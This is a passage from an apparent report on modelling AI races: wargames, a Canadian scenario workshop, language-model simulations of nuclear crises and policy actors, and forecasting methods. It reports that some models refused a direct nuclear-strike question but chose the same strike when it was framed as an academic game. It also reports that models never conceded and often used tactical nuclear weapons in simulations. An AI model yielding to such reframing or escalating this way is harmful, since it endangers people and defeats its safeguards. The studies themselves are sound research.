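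Games also expose misunderstandings. A team may think its rival is ignoring safety when the rival is doing safety research in secret to avoid giving away clues about its progress. Government players often kept worrying about misinformation while companies were close to automating much of the economy. Many players resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future, even though the East India Company once ruled much of India. Such reactions show which possibilities people in similar jobs might overlook, though they don't show what will happen.

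There is some evidence that role-play can also predict decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people forecast conflicts badly when they only imagined themselves in another party's position, and much better when they acted out the roles together. This supports having people play the actors instead of relying on a modeller's guesses about what each side wants. The support is weaker for games about a race to superintelligence, because the technology is also hypothetical and there are no real decisions yet to compare with the players'.

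### The Canadian workshop

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a day of scenario discussions. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted the meeting with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes guided group discussions, with no turns and no facilitator ruling on moves.

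The organisers used three variables: how fast AI capabilities grow (five values), whether people can control AI (two) and how many actors are at the frontier (three). From the 30 possible combinations, they selected five scenarios for 2030, favouring extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them. Three of the five involve superintelligence. In two of those, people can control it, which the organisers considered highly unlikely but included because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

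Two discussions covered nearly the same scenario, in which one country has the only controllable superintelligence. When that country was the US, participants argued about how much good the system might do and named nuclear war as the main risk, perhaps because a rival would strike before the gap grew too wide. When it was China, they identified no benefits, and some said it would mean the end of the world. Some difference is understandable because Canada is an American ally, but a modeller who asked this group to score outcomes would get payoffs that depend heavily on which country won. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, people who played China usually made it at least as careful about safety as the US.

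One workshop participant observed that the riskiest scenarios had superintelligence in the fewest hands, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams usually make a disaster less likely. Both could be right, because the model covers only accidents, whereas the workshop participants also considered tyranny and pre-emptive attacks. Adding actors can therefore raise one risk while lowering another, and a modeller who combines these risks into a single outcome variable has to decide how bad each outcome would be.

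Participants also recommended systems for reporting AI incidents, monitoring of AI capabilities with agreed triggers for action, and archives that would survive a digital collapse. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's overarching finding is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including human-level AI or superintelligence within five years. They argue that even a 5 per cent chance would justify preparing, which may well be sound but doesn't depend on anything that happened in Ottawa.

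By August 2026, a Canadian policy paper (RAS-NSA, 2026) had cited the exercise as concluding that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years, and had omitted the rest of the range. The organisers had set the date and put superintelligence into most of the scenarios before the security officials arrived, but a reader could take the conclusion as the officials' own forecast.

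## Simulations in which language models play the actors

Games with human players are too slow for careful comparisons. Testing in Intelligence Rising whether secret research makes war more likely could take 17 years of sessions, whereas a single study can include thousands of games between language models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) covers 3,604 games about a dispute over Greenland, in which each of eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada.

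Most of these simulations repeat the same steps:

1. A program sends each model a prompt that describes its role, the rules, what has happened so far and usually a menu of actions.
2. Each model returns a choice, often with its reasons.
3. The program works out the results, updates the state of the world and adds the new events to the next prompt.

These simulations are cheap to repeat and can produce moves that the modeller did not foresee. A language model playing State A could offer chips to State B in exchange for inspections, which no player in RAND's game could do. The model's output also includes written reasons for its choices, although those reasons may not be what produced the choices. Many modellers give up open-ended moves and use a fixed menu, because a program can score menu choices.

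### Variables hidden in the prompt

In the invented crisis model, anyone could see that secrecy had a weight of 0.3 and try another number. When a language model plays State A, its reaction to secrecy depends on the wording of the prompt and the text its developer trained it on. The modeller can only estimate how much secrecy affects State A's behaviour by changing the prompt and rerunning the simulation.

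Naming a real country in a simulation brings in variables that the modeller did not list. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios. They placed different real states in otherwise identical situations, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sound strategy, since states have different doctrines. For example, in a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But a modeller who swaps the US and China to see what happens when China leads also swaps everything the models have learned about the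 two countries.

The language of the prompt can matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test with nine fixed rounds of escalation, in which the model decides only the tenth round and only the language varies. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but made the same decision when the prompt presented it as a move in an academic game.

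A single run shows little, because a model can answer the same prompt differently from run to run. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the prompts. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

### Nuclear crises without concessions

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the opposing leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The 21 games covered seven kinds of crisis and lasted 329 turns in total. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention.

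Eight of the 30 actions were concessions of some kind, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any of them took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.

Payne suggests that training may make it hard for models to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design may also have contributed. Every game ended with a winner, usually by knockout, so a compromise may have looked like a step towards losing.

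The prompts probably explain another result. Payne reports that in every game between a rising power and a declining one, the models reasoned that they should act before the opportunity passed. Payne takes this as support for the theory that shifts in power encourage risk-taking. But in one explanation Claude mentioned being told in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again, so the models were at least partly repeating their instructions.

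Deadlines seemed to change the models' behaviour. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one, while Claude won all six games without a deadline and two of six with one. The samples are small, and Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have made the difference.

The program also contributed to the worst outcomes, because it occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. Three players reached all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the program raised its already drastic choices to the maximum.

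### One model in three studies

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with graduate policy and business students who had taken part in four simulations. These covered the Arctic, the Middle East, tensions between the US and China over Taiwan, and a wildfire in the US. Each group of students played one actor and, in each round, chose an economic, a security and a political action from menus of three to six options. The models received the same briefings and menus.

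In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time, with Gemini and Claude matching them most often. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. This is roughly what chance would produce, since picking at random from three to six options would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

Solopova and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing complexity of the scenarios, but their prompt could explain it more simply. They asked one model to decide for all the actors and for both rounds in a single reply, so the models chose their second actions without seeing any results from the first. The students had discussed those results before choosing again.

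The comparison also doesn't show how often two groups of students playing the same actor would have agreed, because there seems to have been only one group per actor. If two groups would have agreed half the time, the best models did as well as could be expected in the first round.

In their explanations, all six models emphasised stability and cooperation, and ChatGPT 5.2 was among the most cooperative. This seems inconsistent with GPT-5.2's conduct in Payne's games, where it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. Jensen and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 too, and it recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers about crises. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a single game. But even a 2 per cent chance on each of 11 turns, the average length of the deadline games, would lead to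 nuclear use in only about a fifth of games.

The set-up seems to matter at least as much as the model. Cooperative language is also weak evidence of cautious behaviour. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes and called them "controlled" and "strictly limited".

### Players who are too much alike

*Humans Are More Diverse* runs Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race experiment on seven language models and compares them with 340 of the original human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. On this measure, GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human players, at 54 per cent.

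But similar averages can come from very different races. If half of all players always choose Safe, the other half always choose Unsafe, and the program pairs them at random, one race in four has no unsafe move. If every player instead tosses a coin in every round, the average is still 50 per cent, but the chance that a nine-round race has no unsafe move is one in 262,144. A modeller who matched only the average, using coin tosses, would wrongly conclude that safe races almost never happen.

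The researchers compared whole races with an algorithm that groups similar sequences of moves. It found eleven patterns, all of which occurred among the human players. Every Claude Opus 5 player fell into one of two patterns, and 95 per cent of the GPT-5-nano players fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano's average resembled the human one, but more than half of its sequences fitted no pattern.

The models also responded to risk in their own ways. Claude Opus 5 nearly always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk of a setback was 10 per cent and hardly ever did when it was 90 per cent. People behaved much the same at 60 and 90 per cent, so the model's response may be wiser than theirs, but it is a poor guide to how people act. A modeller could get more variety by mixing several models, but would then have to choose each model's share of the players, as with any other weight.

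Giving the models different personalities is another common remedy. In this race, changing the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk was almost unrelated to unsafe play. The description worked as an instruction, so a modeller who varies it largely determines the result.

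Some models may not follow the game. When tested, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. Larger models would probably do much better, but the test did not include them.

The same lack of variety appears outside this game. According to *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), a very large study of "twins" (models set up to imitate particular people) found less variation among the twins than among the people on 154 of 164 measures. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that models can reproduce a group's overall level of cooperation without reproducing how its individual members behave. This is a serious weakness in simulations of an AI race, because one unusual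 leader could decide the outcome.

### PolicyCast: one analyst or many actors?

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated actors against evidence about real policies. Its dataset, PolicyCast, contains 1,260 AI policies and 711 published expert analyses. A model reads a policy summary and predicts whether the policy will pass, which parties it will affect, and whether each will gain or lose.

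The main comparison used 153 policies from 2024 or later and 34 kinds of actor, such as chipmakers and leading AI companies. Le and colleagues asked the questions in two ways. In the joint version, they used one prompt to have the model judge all the actors at once as a neutral analyst. In the other version, they prompted the model separately for each actor, telling it that it was that actor and should reason only from that actor's interests.

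For gains and losses, the researchers used a score called *macro-F1*. It starts from two proportions for each possible answer. Precision is the share of the model's "gain" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of actual gains that the model finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for gains and the F1 for losses, so a model cannot score well by ignoring the less common answer. In this test, the more common answer was right 64 per cent of the time. A model that always gave that answer would have an accuracy of 64 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 0.39, the average of 0.78 for that answer (precision 0.64, recall 1) and zero for the other.

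The joint prompt did better with all three models:

| Macro-F1 for gains and losses | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint prompt | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Separate actors | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Separate actors who read one another's answers and revise once | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Splitting the task among separate actors lowered performance by 0.07 to 0.12, and letting them see one another's answers didn't reverse the drop. The joint prompt was also better at identifying which actors a policy would affect.

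Le and colleagues conclude that seeing all the actors together helps a model. That may be right, but the joint prompt also asks for an analyst's view, while the separate prompts ask for role-play. The scoring favours the analyst's view because another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, extracted the correct answers from articles by experts. A model playing an AI company that sincerely regards a law as harmful is therefore marked wrong if the experts thought the company would benefit. A neutral analyst judging one actor at a time would have been a useful third version.

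The comparison still counts against the assumption that more actors make a forecast more realistic. Describing the actors more fully did not reliably help either. When Le and colleagues added what each actor does, wants and fears, the score of DeepSeek-V3's separate actors fell from 0.61 to 0.45. Adding 16 examples of earlier policies and their effects then raised it to 0.72, so facts about similar cases seem to have helped more than detailed descriptions of the actors.

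Letting the actors communicate did not consistently improve the score. On 20 policies, Qwen2.5-72B's score fell by 0.09 when actors sent messages to chosen partners, and by 0.04 when everyone could read everyone's answers. In a debate format the score stayed level, mainly because the actors changed only 4 per cent of their answers.

In a longer test on 151 policies, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 59 to 65 per cent after 20 rounds of messages, but its macro-F1 barely moved, from 0.59 to 0.61. The actors had drifted towards the more common answer, so judging them by accuracy alone would give the false impression that exchanging messages had made them better informed.

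Predicting whether a policy would pass depended mostly on where it came from. On 99 bills, a rule based only on whether a bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. A model given the text of the bill scored 0.80, or 0.89 when also given a list of earlier events. A discussion among eight agents, summarised by another prompt, scored 0.96, the study's best result for simulated actors. However, 64 per cent of the bills predated the training of the agents' models, so the training data may have included the results of many of the votes.

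### Persuasion, or a longer menu?

Le and colleagues also tested whether simulated actors persuade one another. They took 121 cases in which an actor played by DeepSeek-V3 had accepted a proposal from another actor. They then put the recipient back in the same situation, changed one part of its prompt and had another model judge whether it took the proposed action:

| What the recipient read | Share that took the action |
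|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% |
| The partner's full pitch | 35.5% |
| The action named as an available option, with no pitch | 40.5% |

The pitch made the action six times as common, but just naming the action (last row) was at least as effective. The five-point difference between the two could be chance, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for what the pitch added to a bare mention runs from −12.8 to +2.5 points. The arguments therefore added little or nothing, and the recipients mainly needed someone to mention the option.

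This makes the menu one of the most influential settings in such a simulation. In the invented crisis model, admitting inspectors lowers the chance of a crisis from 25.6 to 19.6 per cent. If a language model plays State A and admits inspectors as often as DeepSeek-V3's actors took an action that nobody had mentioned, the average chance of a crisis is 25.3 per cent. If the modeller names inspections as an option and State A admits inspectors 40.5 per cent of the time, the average falls to 23.2 per cent, although State A itself is unchanged. The experiment covered only one model and only proposals that it had already accepted once, so the exact figures will not carry over to other simulations.

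Language models won't necessarily choose an action just because it is available. In Payne's games, they used none of the eight concessions. Each concession was one of 30 options in a contest that somebody had to win, whereas the replay pointed the recipient to a single action. The models' choices probably depend on the length of the list and how the prompt introduces it, as well as on its contents.

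A menu can also misrepresent what a model would otherwise do. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. In arms control, where the original choice was to cooperate or not, the models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating under certain conditions. Real negotiations over an AI treaty would mostly be about such conditions, and a yes-or-no menu leaves them out.

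Instructions can have an even larger effect than menus. In a PolicyCast simulation of the 2022 American chip export controls, the actors formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. When the actors were instructed to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions did. Each version ran only once, but the change is too large to ignore. Readers who each saw only one of the runs could reach opposite conclusions about whether the two countries can cooperate on chips.

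Simulations can also make a less obvious error, naming the right participants in a coalition but getting their relationship wrong. Simulated versions of Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other to supply computing power for a US research programme. In reality, the two companies contributed separately to a programme that the government had convened, with $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft.

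### Do newer models do better?

The models in PolicyCast's main comparison are old by late 2026. The version of GPT-3.5 dates from 2023, and the other two were trained on data that ends around 2024. One advantage of an old model is that its training data should not include the outcomes of recent policies, but even this is uncertain. GPT-3.5 has a stated cutoff of September 2021, yet its answers to four of six questions about events from 2023 onwards contained telling details.

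*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tests two much newer models, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol, on a related task, predicting what happens next in the board game Diplomacy when given every player's orders. GPT-6-Sol predicted the result exactly 40.5 per cent of the time and GPT-6-Luna 29.1 per cent. A simple rule that assumed all orders would succeed was exactly right 51.1 per cent of the time. GPT-6-Sol beat the rule on a score that gives credit for partly correct answers, so it seems to have got most of the board right even when it made a mistake.

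Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model that the researchers had trained on examples of the task, was exactly right 65.1 per cent of the time. PolicyCast shows the same pattern. When Le and colleagues sorted the actors into 12 broad categories, a small model trained on earlier policies scored 0.85 for gains and losses, against 0.67 at most for the much larger models that had only a prompt. (Part of this lead may be an artefact, because automatic methods produced some of the answers in both the training and the test data, and the small model could have learned their habits.)

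The Diplomacy test covers working out the results of moves, which is the program's job, and not choosing the moves. It suggests modellers should leave the rules of the world to ordinary code where they can, as Payne did. It doesn't show whether the newest models would still do better as one analyst than as many actors.

### The case for exploration

Many researchers who use the method do not claim that it predicts anything. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses language models to test mechanisms from international relations theory, without claiming that the models mirror states or leaders. *TradeWar* (2026) presents its trade negotiations as a research testbed that is not meant for policy recommendations.

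Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) make the strongest argument for the method in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, where they call their simulation a "hypothesis generator". They simulate the market around AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. Language models make monthly decisions for six AI companies, a regulator and four kinds of investor, while fixed rules determine how customers and the media react. The researchers can then change one thing, such as whether the test questions are public, and follow its effects through the whole market, which nobody could do in the real market.

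In the simulation, keeping the questions secret narrowed the gap between a system's score and its customers' satisfaction on ten of thirteen benchmarks but widened it on the other three. The same three benchmarks were exceptions in all ten runs with language models. This gives researchers something specific to look for in real benchmarks, but it doesn't show that any of them would behave the same way.

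Dave and colleagues also ran the simulation with simple rules in place of the language models, and the effect had the same direction on 12 of the 13 benchmarks. This makes the finding more credible, since it doesn't depend on the quirks of one model, but it also means that the language models contributed little to it. In a smaller comparison, about conflicts of interest among evaluators, the effect on market concentration went in opposite directions depending on whether rules or language models made the decisions. A modeller would need evidence from real companies to know which of these two results to believe.

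Researchers who favour the method attach conditions to it:

- Run the simulation many times, with several different language models and with a version that uses none, as Dave and colleagues did.
- Label each assumption according to whether it comes from data, has some indirect support or is simply the modeller's choice. Dave and colleagues do this too, and they admit that they simply chose what each benchmark measures, on which all their scores depend.
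- Change the order of the options, the acting state and the wording, and check whether the menu leaves out answers that the models would give. Jensen and colleagues recommend this wherever there is no correct answer to compare with.
- Calibrate the models against what is known about human reasoning, which Payne considers essential if the results are to be useful for strategy.

The last condition is the hardest to meet for an AI race, because there are few human decisions to compare the simulated ones with. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for stricter checks on simulations of human groups but leaves out those in which the agents represent states. According to *SocioVerse2* (2026), comparing two simulated futures, such as one with a treaty and one without, shows only what follows under the model's assumptions.

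## How to test a variable list

Few readers of a scenario study can rerun its simulation or question its experts, but anyone can check its list of variables. Five questions are enough to find most of the problems:

1. Where does each number come from?
2. Would two people who measured a variable separately get the same value?
3. Do any entries overlap?
4. What is missing?
5. Does the result survive when somebody drops an entry or adds one?

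The page "Multi-Actor Strategic Landscape" in the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work about AI risk, is a useful test case. It lists 55 variables in six groups, whereas CFG kept nine variables and the latest British scenarios have six. The page's figures are worth checking, but nobody should use them as facts about AI.

### Where the numbers come from

In print, a measurement looks the same as an expert's guess or a number the modeller made up. The wiki page gives American investment in AI as $109 billion and Chinese investment as about $1 billion, yet it puts the ratio at 12 to 1 instead of about 109 to 1. A ratio of 12 to 1 implies about $9 billion of Chinese investment, which is much closer to the $7.8 billion Stanford reported for 2023. The ratio is probably right and the Chinese amount wrong, but readers shouldn't have to guess which figure to trust.

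How much such an error matters depends on the rule that uses the number. Suppose closeness in the invented crisis model is China's investment divided by America's, with secrecy and haste at 0.8 and 0.5 as before. If America's investment is corrected from 109 times China's to 12 times, the chance of a crisis rises only slightly, from 13.8 to 15.3 per cent, because the rule adds the three variables. If the rule multiplied them, the same correction would make a crisis nine times as likely.

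The page also attributes 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in risk to the actor's identity without showing a calculation, although any such share depends on the ranges of the inputs. Suppose two actors are equally likely to lead, and the average risk is 10 per cent under one and 20 per cent under the other. Identity accounts for half the variance if the risk under each actor typically differs from its average by five points, but only a fifth if it differs by ten. In this example, a share between 40 and 60 per cent requires a typical deviation between 4.1 and 6.1 points, and it's hard to see how anyone could know the deviation that precisely for a catastrophe that has never happened.

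A later version of the page calls its core numbers illustrative, which is a welcome correction. Invented numbers can be useful in an example, and the crisis model uses only invented numbers. But a variance share is supposed to be the result of an analysis, so it doesn't illustrate much if nobody has done the analysis.

### Measuring the same thing twice

Two careful people could disagree about what "investment in AI" means. One might count only venture capital, while another adds company spending on data centres and government funding. The choice could change China's total a good deal, because the state has a large role in its economy.

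The identity of the leading actor is even harder to record. When Anthropic withdrew its newest models on the government's orders in June 2026, one analyst might have said the company still controlled them, and another that the government did. This ambiguity is serious if actor identity is meant to explain half the variance in risk.

The obvious test is to have two people score the same cases without consulting each other. Their raw rate of agreement can be flattering, though, because people who nearly always give the same answer will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

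kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts decide which of 20 AI agreements are binding. Each calls 16 of them binding, and they give the same answer for 16 of the 20, or 80 per cent. Two people who answered at random in those proportions would agree 68 per cent of the time, so kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is only 0.38. Definitions with explicit thresholds, like CFG's requirement that at least 20 countries or regions sign, should raise kappa.

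### Overlaps

The wiki page lists "combined risk" beside the risks that make it up. This is harmless in a glossary but causes problems in a model. A weighted sum would count every component twice, once under its own name and once in the total. A sensitivity analysis that varied all the entries separately would include impossible cases, such as one where every component is zero and the combined risk is 20 per cent. Readers could also mistake an arrow from a component to the total for a causal claim, when it only shows how the total is defined.

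It isn't obvious how to combine the risks either. The page's four risks add up to 26 per cent, but this is the chance of at least one happening only if no two can happen together. If they are independent, the chance is 23.6 per cent, because the simple sum counts worlds with two catastrophes twice. If they overlapped as much as possible, the chance would equal the largest of the four, which the two totals imply is between 6.5 and about 10 per cent. The same four estimates can therefore support a total of 26 per cent or less than half of that. The result of the safety rolls in Intelligence Rising similarly depended on whether several AI systems would fail together.

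### Gaps

Even a list of 55 variables can leave out something important. One way to look for gaps is to take past events and ask which variable each would have changed. Recent examples include the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres, the government's order to Anthropic and the companies' September call for slower development. If an event mattered but would not have changed any variable on the list, the list is missing something.

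Another way to test a list is to have a second team write its own without seeing the original. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for variables. Suppose the second team lists 40 variables, 25 of which are also among the original 55. The estimated number of relevant variables is 55 × 40 / 25, or 88. The two lists contain 70 different variables between them, so about 18 are missing from both. This estimate is probably too low, because experts who have read the same papers tend to list and overlook the same variables.

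A list also doesn't show how its entries affect one another. Each of 55 variables could affect any of the other 54, which allows 2,970 directed links. An expert who spent five minutes on each, enough only to judge whether the link exists and roughly how strong it is, would need more than six working weeks. Most pairs of variables have no direct connection worth modelling, but someone has to decide which links to leave out.

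### Dropping and adding entries

The simplest test of a result is to remove one variable at a time and recalculate. In the ministry's comparison of two states, State B led State A by 68.3 to 66.7 with equal weights on compute, deployment and talent:

| Variable removed | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 68.3 |
| Compute | 55.0 | 77.5 |
| Deployment | 80.0 | 57.5 |
| Talent | 65.0 | 70.0 |

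B still leads if the ministry drops compute or talent from the variable list, but not if it drops deployment. The ministry should therefore report that B's lead depends on including deployment.

Removing entries one at a time can give false reassurance when a list contains near-duplicates. If chips and data centres are both on the list, removing either one changes little because the other carries most of the same information. Removing both might reverse the result, so it is safer to test the removal of whole groups as well. The wiki's six groups would make this easy, but the claim about actor identity doesn't rest on a calculation that could be rerun.

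### What the long list is good for

The page is still useful as a checklist for people about to build a model. A team could apply CFG's test of decision relevance to the 55 entries, keep perhaps eight, and publish a sentence on why it dropped each of the others. A long list also helps a team see which experts it lacks, since nobody is likely to be competent to judge all six groups.

Researchers in other fields have tested whether models with more variables make better predictions, but nobody has tested this for AI competition.

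### Four variables and 141 crises

In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tried to forecast civil wars, the collapse of democracies and similar crises two years ahead. They worked with the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. Their data covered about 7,500 country-years (one country in one year) from 1955 to 2003, and a crisis began in only 141 of them, or 1.9 per cent. They had two years of earlier data for 117 of these crises.

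They compared each of these 117 countries with three countries from the same region that had stayed stable. For example, if a crisis began in an African country in 1969, they used 1967 data for that country and three stable African countries. They repeated the comparison with two more random sets of stable countries and kept the variables that improved accuracy in every set.

Goldstone and colleagues had expected to need a complex model with many variables. To their surprise, they found nothing that beat a model with four:

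- the type of regime, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy
- infant mortality, relative to the world average
- armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries
- severe discrimination by the state against a minority

This model correctly classified just over 80 per cent of the countries heading for a crisis and a similar share of the stable ones. The paper lists 38 other variables that were not statistically significant when added, including inflation, inequality, ethnic diversity and the share of young people. Neural networks, which can find complicated patterns that a simple regression misses, did not do substantially better.

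A rejected variable may still affect the outcome. Income per head, for example, failed to improve a model that already included infant mortality. But poor countries generally have high infant mortality, so the model probably already contained most of the useful information about income. This overlap problem is a reason not to read a short list of predictors as a complete list of causes.

The weights in the model are much less certain than its accuracy might suggest. Other things being equal, the odds of a crisis were about 37 times as high in a partial democracy with bitter factional politics as in a full autocracy, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 13.5 to 101, even with data on 117 crises. Someone modelling an AI race has no past crises to estimate from, so they can hardly claim to know the weight on secrecy to the nearest tenth.

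Goldstone and colleagues also tested a well-known ten-variable model of civil war by James Fearon and David Laitin. On the same data, it classified 71 per cent of the crises correctly, against 82 per cent for the four-variable model. The comparison was not quite fair to the larger model, whose six extra variables did not make up for two disadvantages: Fearon and Laitin had designed it for civil wars only, and Goldstone and colleagues had chosen their own variables to suit these data.

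The political scientist James Vreeland raised an objection that matters for any variable list. The experts who record factionalism count some low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, as a sign of it. A model that uses factionalism to predict civil war may therefore be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of violence and protest, and the effect of regime type hardly changed. This answers the objection well, but experts who know a country later collapsed may still be quicker to see factionalism in its past.

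### A test on later years

The more demanding test covered 1995 to 2004. For each year, Goldstone and colleagues estimated the weights from earlier data only and ranked the world's stable countries by risk. They then checked where crises began:

| Country-years, 1995–2004 | Crisis began | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth of estimated risk | 18 | 233 |
| Other four fifths | 3 | 992 |

The model placed 18 of the 21 crises in the highest fifth. A country in that fifth was about 24 times as likely to have a crisis as one ranked lower. Yet only 7 per cent of the 251 warnings were followed by a crisis, because crises are rare. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the response is to send a diplomat, but not if it is to send troops. A forecaster who predicted stability everywhere would have been right 98 per cent of the time without identifying a single crisis, so accuracy alone is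 a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare outcomes.

The test was also easier than it looks. The weights came from earlier years, but Goldstone and colleagues chose the variables using data that included 17 of the 21 crises. The model put three of the four new crises in the highest fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases are very few.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues later checked the model in *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019). It had predicted best in exactly the period the original study used for its test, and relatively poorly in more recent years. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies the model had rated as fairly low risk, explained only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems with models of armed conflict and of nonviolent uprisings, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. A variable list can therefore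 pass a fair test and still go out of date. With AI this could happen within a couple of years, as it did to the low end of the British capability scale.

### Significant but unhelpful

Researchers often include a variable because its effect is *statistically significant*, meaning that a relationship as strong as the one observed would rarely appear by chance. In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) took two of the most influential civil-war models and compared how significant each variable was with how much it improved prediction. They found that significance could be a misleading guide to which variables matter most, and argued that conflict researchers had produced many significant results but little accurate guidance about where war would break out.

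A variable can be statistically significant and still be a poor predictor. Suppose civil wars begin in 2 per cent of country-years in mountainous countries and 1 per cent elsewhere. With 5,000 country-years of each kind, there would be 100 wars in mountainous countries and 50 elsewhere. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times, so the variable is highly significant. But a forecaster who predicted peace for a mountainous country in a given year would still have a 98 per cent chance of being right. Warnings for every mountainous country would cover half of all country-years and miss a third of the wars.

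The longer the list, the more likely it is that some irrelevant variable will look significant by chance. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, about one irrelevant variable in 20 does. With 55 irrelevant and independent variables, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one will look significant. Anyone who tested all 2,970 links between the wiki's variables should expect about 149 significant results even if no variable affected any other.

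### Thousands of variables, 160 teams

The clearest test of a very long variable list comes from research on families. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict six outcomes for children and their households when the children were 15, including school grades, eviction and the loss of a parent's job. The data covered 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables on each from the child's birth to age nine.

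The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half the families and kept the rest to themselves. Teams could use any method they liked, and 160 submitted valid predictions. The organisers scored them on families whose outcomes nobody outside had seen, using this measure:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the prediction) / (squared errors of always guessing the average)

A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means that the team did no better than guessing the average for every family. Salganik and colleagues report best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.19 corresponds to a reduction of only 10 per cent in the typical error, and a score of 0.05 to less than 3 per cent.

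The organisers also had an expert choose four variables for a simple benchmark: the mother's education, marital status and race or ethnicity at the child's birth, plus the outcome or a close equivalent at age nine. The best of the 160 entries was only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many were worse. The teams used very different techniques, but their predictions were much closer to one another than to the truth, so averaging them hardly helped. The same could easily happen with a panel of AI models or experts who all rely on the same information, and their agreement would then be poor evidence that they were right.

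R² is not an ideal measure for rare events. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025), a reanalysis of the contest, points out that scores are hard to compare between outcomes with different frequencies. Only 6 per cent of families in the training data had faced eviction, while 23 per cent had a parent in job training. But a different measure would not change the basic comparison between predictions from four variables and predictions from thousands, since both are for the same outcomes in the same families.

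Salganik and colleagues recommend that policymakers check whether a complex model beats a simple model or an expert before relying on it. That advice applies to AI scenarios better than the scores do. A modeller with 55 variables could publish the result of a four-variable version next to the main result, so that readers could see what the other 51 added.

### Why more variables can help and hurt

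Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, explain the disappointing scores by dividing the expected squared error into two parts:

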